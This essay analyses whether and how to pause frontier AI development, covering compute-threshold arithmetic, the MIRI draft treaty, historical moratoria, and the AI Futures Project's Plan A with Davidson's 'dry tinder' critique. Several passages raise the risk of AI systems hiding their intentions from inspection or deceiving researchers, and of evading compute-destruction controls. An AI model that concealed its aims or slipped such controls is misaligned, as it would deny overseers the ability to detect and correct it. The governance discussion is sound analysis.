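A limited trial is often a good compromise. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that runs a pilot learns, at a small cost, how AI would work in its own offices and can still walk away, whereas waiting would teach it nothing about this. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress should slow adoption. All this depends on a small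 trial being unable to cause a large disaster, which is safe to assume for a bank's new chatbot but not for a system that might copy itself out of the laboratory.

People may also learn more from a later pause than from an earlier one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at two points in AI development. What researchers learn in the early pause makes more of the subsequent development safer, but becomes less useful as the models change. In the later pause, researchers have stronger models to study and may learn more each month, but that knowledge comes too late to reduce the earlier dangers. The early pause is best if research is equally productive at both times and its results apply fully to later models. Otherwise the later pause may be better, so a government that could win support for only one would have to weigh these effects when deciding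 its timing.

### Would future people use the option well?

Longtermists disagree about how far to trust future decision-makers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the main argument for keeping their options open. People today may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best futures. There is therefore great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability.

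*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, an agent gains on average by pausing to refine its values before it acts. This gives some formal support for the value of a reversible safe state. But the theorem assumes the agent actually refines its values, and a government might use the pause for something else.

The philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to human survival. He wrote in 2014, in a passage that Rozendal quotes in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct" later. Someone unsure whether the future will be good could therefore support survival for now and leave the final decision to people who know more.

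Rozendal replies that this option exists only if future people are able and motivated to change course. A world of wise, powerful and well-coordinated people would probably be going well already. The worlds that most need to change course are those ruled by a cruel regime or a hostile AI, where nobody with good intentions has the power to change it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection, mostly from people worried about futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. One of them, Anthony DiGiovanni, adds that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected enough, the distances could make it very hard for them to coordinate later.

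Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree that the option value of survival is small, because most of the harm they expect comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. They still favour preventing extinction, because they think powerful future agents will probably care about many of the things people care about now. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the collection, thinks option value has some weight, because future people will know more and may discover that today's moral priorities are mistaken. But Gloor doesn't think it has enough weight to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who is almost certain that reducing suffering matters most.

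The sceptics seem right that survival alone doesn't guarantee a good choice later. But their argument is about extinction, as a commenter on the collection noted when asking for a narrower title. It is a much weaker argument against a short, deliberate delay, since most of the people who would make the decision in five years are already making decisions now, and their faults are familiar. The objection even gives these decision-makers a reason to delay before a point of no return, while people with decent motives still have some control.

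Another commenter thought the argument worked best when the person keeping the options open would also be the one to choose among them, and didn't trust humanity as a whole to choose well. The commenter wrote that it would not be reassuring if machines bent on making paperclips paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Waiting longer allows more learning, but it also gives the decision more time to pass to people or machines with worse values.

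### "Not yet" and "never"

A decision to wait and a decision never to act look the same while both last, but they can have very different values. In the OECD chapter's main example, a country can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, and waiting to find out is worth 230. The promise is worth less because it would make the country keep even an ordinary forest.

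In the AI example, if people are sure to learn the truth and the wait can't lapse, waiting is the best choice whenever the AI's chance of success is between about 8% and 87.5%. Giving up the AI for good is best only if the chance is below about 8%. Someone who is very pessimistic about a technology can therefore still have good reason to delay it rather than give it up permanently.

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. Its best policy is to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. This is a good argument against hovering for ever, but a crew with a faulty engine might still want to hover while they repaired it. Bostrom adds that, unlike the rocket's problem, the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

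A temporary AI pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that opposes a long pause, argues that governments would probably extend a temporary one by default. If companies had to prove their systems safe before the pause ended, they might fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even from close inspection. Governments might also fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, and so keep extending it. These are good reasons to agree before a pause begins on what evidence would be enough to end it, and to require less than proof.

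A delay can also become irreversible. MichaelA warns that people who wait may miss the one moment when a policy could have passed. The OECD chapter finds that climate policy carries irreversible risks either way. Governments may spend money they can't recover on unnecessary controls if they act early, or allow warming they can't undo if they wait. If AI is delayed, people who die in the meantime lose whatever benefits it would have brought them.

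The risk of getting stuck can matter more than the risk of a lapse. Suppose the AI again has an 80% chance of success and people are sure to learn the truth, but they may have to wait forever and be left with the 40 even if the news is good. Waiting is then better than acting only if the chance of getting stuck is below 1 in 16, whereas with the risk of a lapse, waiting could still be better at a chance of nearly 1 in 6. If the AI had only a 50% chance of success, waiting would be better as long as the chance of getting stuck was below one half.

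Germany's experience with nuclear power shows how a temporary pause can become a lasting one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recounts how this became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. The last ones shut down in 2023. But World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers and other experts has told the government that a restart is technically feasible. They are not neutral, but if they are right, Germany could still reverse the closure fifteen years after the moratorium.

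## How long can a decision not to build a technology last?

Germany could close its reactors without anyone else's agreement, and its decision held even though France kept running reactors across the border. A company that decides not to build a dangerous AI system has less control over the outcome, because its decision doesn't bind its rivals. If they are close behind, one of them will soon build the system anyway.

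The leading AI companies are very close in ability. In mid-September 2026 the research group Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on an index that combines many tests of ability (*AI software progress*). The best score on that index has been rising by about 14 points a year (*Trends in AI*), so OpenAI's lead was equal to about seven weeks of progress.

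Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail the best closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's overall score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models in October, put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. All these figures compare public models, and companies may have reached the same scores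 earlier in private.

The lag between a leader and its followers may understate what the leader gains by stopping, because followers copy its ideas and train their models on its outputs, and would probably slow down if it stopped. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A company that had kept a similar ability to itself would have delayed its spread by perhaps half a year.

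A country that paused AI development alone would gain little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States did so, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, they might gain a couple of years.

### Better methods and cheaper chips

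Even a halt that covered every country would become less effective over time. Most proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), because inspectors can count chips but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and training data.

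Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is higher, at a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and fifty. Ho admits that this guess could easily change. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computing power used to train a model that matches a capability level earlier models had already reached.

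Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. This makes it more affordable to break a legal limit on operations, but it doesn't change what can be trained within the limit, because a given model still needs the same number of operations. If the computing requirement also falls threefold each year, the cost of training a given model falls about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost a million in less than five years.

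### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that a dangerous system would need *D* operations with today's methods, that the law allows *L*, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the system needs *D*/*g*^*t* operations. The limit stops working when this equals *L*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*D*/*L*)/ln(*g*) years.

Nobody knows *D*. If it were 10²⁷ and the limit were 10²⁴, building the system would at first take a thousand times more than the limit allows. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit would prevent anyone from building it for 6.3 years. The table also shows what happens if governments set the limit ten times lower.

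| Annual fall in computing needed | Limit 1,000 times below the requirement | Limit 10,000 times below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 years | 35 years |
| 2-fold | 10 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 4 years |
| 50-fold | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter makes it last only about two years longer if the requirement falls threefold each year, and one year longer if it falls tenfold. Slowing the research adds much more time. If restrictions cut the annual improvement from 3-fold to 1.3-fold, the original limit would last 20 years longer.

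Progress may also come in jumps. One study that Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold on its own. A similar discovery would use up almost two of the 6.3 years at once, with little warning.

A limit might last longer than the table suggests, because many improvements work best at large scale. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of the measured progress has come from scaling up a few such ideas, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress.

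Better data could shorten a halt. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing power. A halt that starts later may not last as long, because developers could train small models on the very capable systems that companies had already built.

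### Secret projects and fading will

A limit also fails if somebody breaks it in secret, though for now that would be difficult on a large scale. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth of that size. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

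Clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find, and better methods gradually make dangerous work possible on clusters this small. There are also more chips to trace each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold annually, so governments that wait five years to start counting chips will have a far harder job.

The fear of cheating can weaken a halt even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A successful halt might also make the danger seem exaggerated, since the predicted disaster would not have happened.

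Arms-control treaties have a mixed record of lasting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews several. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resembles an AI limit because it capped the size of warships that countries had not yet built. It lapsed in 1936, after several countries had violated it and Japan had given notice. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had broken it, so a treaty can stay in force even when a member disobeys it.

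Even small risks of failure add up. If there were a 5% chance each year that a secret project succeeded and a separate 5% chance that a major power withdrew, a halt would have about a 36% chance of lasting ten years.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement that tries to address all these ways a decision can weaken over time. They published it in November 2025 and presented a revised version at a conference in 2026. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

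| Training run | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous, and to leave a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

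To enforce the limit, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with an undeclared cluster of this size would be slow.

This protection depends on algorithms staying roughly as they are. If they improved threefold every year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. By the third year, a single chip would exceed it. Governments would then have to monitor personal computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

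The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think this ban could be enforceable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

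Under the agreement's inspection rules, a country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, which would have to begin within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use spies and satellites, and a refusal would be suspicious. Two rival powers may not accept stricter rules, but this veto makes the agreement less secure against the two countries most able to break it.

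The coalition would first respond to violations with sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, so they also propose a version that starts with measures to build trust and becomes stricter in stages.

### What is supposed to follow a halt?

The MIRI draft has no fixed end date. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field that has solved problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

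A public statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, sets out a shorter set of conditions. As Scher and colleagues quote it in the conference version, the statement calls for a ban on superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Scientists therefore could not lift the ban by themselves. Neither condition specifies who would measure agreement or support, or how much would be enough.

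In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) separate the ability to stop from the decision to do so. In their favoured scenario, "Off Switch and Halt", governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, then use them to carry out a coordinated halt. Building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, so governments that disagree about the danger could still cooperate on building it, and would gain some value from having the option to halt later. The halt is meant to last until developers can proceed safely, but the paper is a research agenda and leaves open much of how the halt would end.

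Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead of consent. They expect that if one country sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Countries would still build and sell AI while trying to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, so this would not be a general halt. Deterrence is supposed to give countries more time, so that any attempt to build AI that rapidly improves itself happens slowly and under supervision.

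Deterrence through the threat of sabotage has the advantage that no country needs to sign anything. But like a treaty, it can weaken over time, because a country can sabotage only a project it can find. As the computing power needed to build the technology falls, a dangerous project might eventually fit in an ordinary office building. Deterrence also leaves less room for error than a treaty, because a country that mistook a rival's harmless project for a dangerous one might start a war.

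Finke finds that the conditions for ending an agreement involve a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking. Everyone can see when a five-year limit has expired, but its expiry is no evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better guide, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. If the ban could end only once a global AI project existed, any country whose participation was essential could keep the ban in place. If it could end only after a period without AI accidents, opponents of AI would be tempted to cause some.

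None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed specifies what must be achieved for it to end. Finke recommends an initial five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could leave sooner in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long, and the members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider.

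The MIRI draft is meant to last until people agree that it is safe to stop, so it could continue indefinitely if they never agree. Finke's agreement could lapse while the danger remains, because disagreement is enough to end it. The four-month exit weakens it further, because no member could count on more than four months of restraint from the others. Finke would drop the exit if no outsider could build advanced AI.

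### Two halts that ended

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped theirs at the end of October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. They had no treaty or inspectors, and their negotiators could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

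The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

The halt still spared the world almost three years of fallout from the main powers' tests. The talks that accompanied it eventually led to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left out underground tests because they were harder to detect. This partial ban lasted much longer than the halt, which covered all tests but was informal.

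Biologists had a better experience with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For some experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside a laboratory. Scher and colleagues note that the scientists kept a ban on some especially dangerous work, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

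The biologists had several advantages. They had postponed only a few kinds of experiment, and they had a meeting to decide what to do next. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders who could insist on the rules. The industry barely existed, so hardly anyone stood to lose a fortune by waiting. The scientists could also reduce the danger with physical barriers and then learn from small experiments. The nuclear powers had none of these advantages, and their weapons laboratories remained ready to resume.

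An AI halt would resemble the nuclear one in its military rivalry and the DNA one in its dependence on researchers. The nuclear comparison is a good reason to avoid a halt without verification or an agreed next step. It doesn't show that every halt between rivals will collapse, though a large training run is harder to recognise from abroad than a 50-megaton explosion. The DNA comparison supports working out the rules for resuming while the halt is still in force. It is much weaker evidence on whether companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars would wait for those rules, or whether any laboratory could contain a superintelligence as biologists contained bacteria.

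### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced a halt. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks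 included this.

An incident channel could help governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, and regular talks could become the first stage of an agreement like the MIRI draft. But neither government has yet publicly agreed to limit training or to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would favour slower development, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Companies that instead agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and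 Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share safety research. A joint decision to stop training would be much riskier for them without a law or government order, and a company that stops alone has a lead of only weeks or months.

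## Is the world safer or in more danger when a pause ends?

No government has agreed to a long pause in AI development, but a non-profit called the AI Futures Project has described in detail how one might go. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group would like to happen instead, which it calls Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

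Plan A recommends a course of action, assumes that governments follow it, and then tries to predict what would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group behind it, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many ambitious AI plans prove unworkable when someone thinks them through this way. A possible regret of his is that almost nothing important happens in Plan A before the deal with China. He thinks a deal would be more likely if the United States had regulated its own companies first.

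### Four principles

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo reduced Plan A to four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible.

Buying time means preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves as fast as they can. Research would continue at a more ordinary pace. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to make superintelligence safe, partly because an AI with bad aims could hide them until it was too late to correct it.

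To make research transparent, the countries in the chip supply chain would send all new AI chips to secure data centres with inspectors from several countries. Some data centres would train models, run experiments and publish everything they did. Others would only answer customers' questions, and those conversations would stay private. Slow connections between the chips would make the customer data centres very inefficient for training. Outsiders could then see whether a company had broken the safety rules or secretly trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the checking equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

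Slow, public research would also let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo wants several countries to have leading AI companies, because if they were all in one country, its government could nationalise them and leave one person in control of them all.

The principle of reversibility addresses a problem that the other three create. Countries would keep accumulating chips while the deal lasted. If it then broke down, perhaps because of a conflict over Taiwan, countries that no longer trusted one another would probably start racing again, with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails, returning the world roughly to where it was when they signed. This protects against a breakdown, but Plan A also lets governments end the pause deliberately.

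### A pause with very capable AI

"Pause" is a slightly misleading word for Plan A, because AI would become much more capable during it. Governments would hold back new algorithms from about 2030, but companies could still build more powerful systems by using more chips. The real stop would come in the mid-2030s, at "top-expert-dominating AI". These systems would be like the best human experts, but cheaper and faster, and their number would double once or twice a year.

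Life during this pause would be very strange. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their shares. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a dividend.

The pause would come at such a high level of AI capability so that the AI systems could help with alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years, provided they were aligned and weren't deceiving anyone. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. A pause at today's level would leave the world further from superintelligence if it collapsed, but researchers would get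 much less help from AI.

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. These figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. These estimates are personal judgements, and the 15% figure doesn't distinguish between the danger of a planned exit from the pause and the danger of its collapse.

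### The dry tinder objection

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, discusses what happens if a pause collapses. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden towers to study the fire from. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than if the city had built nothing.

Davidson estimates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. According to him, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compared with 2030, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) if a pause collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 times faster (5⁴) if it collapsed in 2040, after four.

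Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that each tenfold increase makes the process about three times faster. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take under each estimate if it would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Increase in computing power | Time needed if each tenfold step makes it 5 times faster | If each step makes it 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
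| 2030 | None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Davidson's growth figures come from a supplement to Plan A, and the arithmetic is right. In the supplement, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or 126-fold over three years. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 each year, and Davidson takes the middle of that range. The two ends of the range would make a collapse in 2040 about 240 or 1,600 times faster, so 600 is a fair central figure for a very uncertain quantity.

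The overhang would be smaller if countries built fewer data centres. Sales of AI computing power now grow 2.5-fold a year. If computing power itself grew at that rate instead of fivefold a year, it would increase 16-fold in three years, which would shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to about 53 days.

The process also probably couldn't keep getting faster at the same rate. A commenter on the *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discussion pointed out that some research takes time however many chips people have, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the original year, a collapse in 2040 would lead to superintelligence in about 37 days instead of 14 hours, and a collapse in 2033 in about 50 days instead of 15. On this assumption, most of the harm from extra chips comes in the first few years of the deal, and the build-up after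 2033 matters much less.

A fifty-day intelligence explosion is still very short. If governments needed a month to notice a violation, confirm it and agree on a response, they would have less than three weeks left, compared with eleven months if the explosion took a year.

Banned algorithms would build up along with chips. Under Plan A, companies could keep studying new algorithms, but an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries would also have the means to do so each year, since Plan A deliberately helps them catch up.

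Davidson thinks this would make the pause unstable and its collapse more dangerous. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, every government would have a reason to act first in case another did. How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. For someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the chance of extinction was only 10%, the build-up could create a new danger.

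### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The authors knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Their answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's new computing power. It resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that the countries would make themselves vulnerable in advance. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States.

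In his interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo replied to the dry tinder objection by calling the destruction a fail-safe. He said countries could carry out Plan A without it, but at greater risk. He also thought that if the deal ended in conflict, countries might well fire missiles at each other's data centres even if nobody had planned for it.

This answers the complaint that Plan A ignores the overhang, but only if the destruction happens quickly. Davidson doubts that inspectors could reliably detect a violation within days, especially if the cheating government had millions of expert AIs looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. That government could also copy its latest model elsewhere before it lost its data centres, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or send troops to defend the sites. Enforcement becomes even harder with three powers. If some of Europe's data centres were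 within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson worries most that leaders would be able to destroy the data centres but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike and suffer retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear would protect a side that cheated. If China caught the United States breaking the deal and destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, so China might prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

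China would also fall further behind the United States by carrying out the threat. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also stores older chips that the other can't destroy, and the United States owns 80% of these and China 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from about two to one to ten to one. China would have reason to carry out the threat only if it believed that the alternative was probably a catastrophe for everyone. The United States would have a stronger motive to punish a Chinese violation, since doing so would restore much of its old lead.

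Both sides would stand to lose an enormous amount. Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough if robots could quickly build new chip factories and those factories could supply new data centres. Each side would also have to leave its factories and robots open to attack by the other, and by then these would make up most of the economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the physical economy.

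One fix he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. Governments would also have to trust an AI with that decision during a pause whose purpose is to find out whether they can trust AI.

### Pausing something else

Thomas Larsen, the lead author, admits he is very uncertain about the best strategy. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks others to work out rival plans in the same depth. Until they do, any comparison will be a little unfair to Plan A, because nobody has looked as hard for faults in the alternatives.

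The simplest alternative is Plan S ("shut it all down"). The authors include it among the options and told a reader in the AI Futures Project discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". Its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. A shutdown would leave fewer chips and less capable AI, so anyone who broke it would start further from superintelligence. But governments might keep the chips they already had, and researchers could still develop ideas on paper. If the shutdown collapsed, a country that had kept its chips and its research staff together would benefit most.

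One reader in the same discussion wanted to use the time Plan S would provide to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. An author replied that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence even faster. He also thought it almost impossible to enhance most of the world's population within 30 years.

Another option is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve. Someone who had worked on the scenario called this "Plan A*" and guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Davidson leans towards a similar plan, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and then let AI improve slowly through better software. Anyone who broke the deal would have far less hardware to use.

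Davidson concedes that this approach has a serious disadvantage. Developers with fewer chips may need more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that nobody can read, rather than large models that reason in ordinary words. He argues that people will have to learn to align such models eventually. Better software, unlike a data centre, can also leak to hidden projects. He would try to prevent this with stronger security and with algorithms that work well only on a very large scale or on special chips.

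He also argues that limiting chips first keeps more options open, because governments can build more later if the software route looks dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. This is a good reason not to build chips too early, but software is no easier to get rid of. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the historical rate, ten years of progress would make each chip about 59,000 times as useful for training, which is more than Plan A's 10,000-fold increase in computing power. If a shortage of chips slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, each chip would be only 14 times as useful.

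In the Forethought comments, a reader of Davidson's essay thought the software route was worse because someone might discover a new way of learning that needed far less data, and because governments would find ideas much harder to regulate than large numbers of chips. Sudden breakthroughs also threaten Plan A, since they could let a small hidden project overtake everyone. A defender of Plan A in the *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discussion replied that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the leading companies use have been rare, and saw no reason to expect more of them under the plan.

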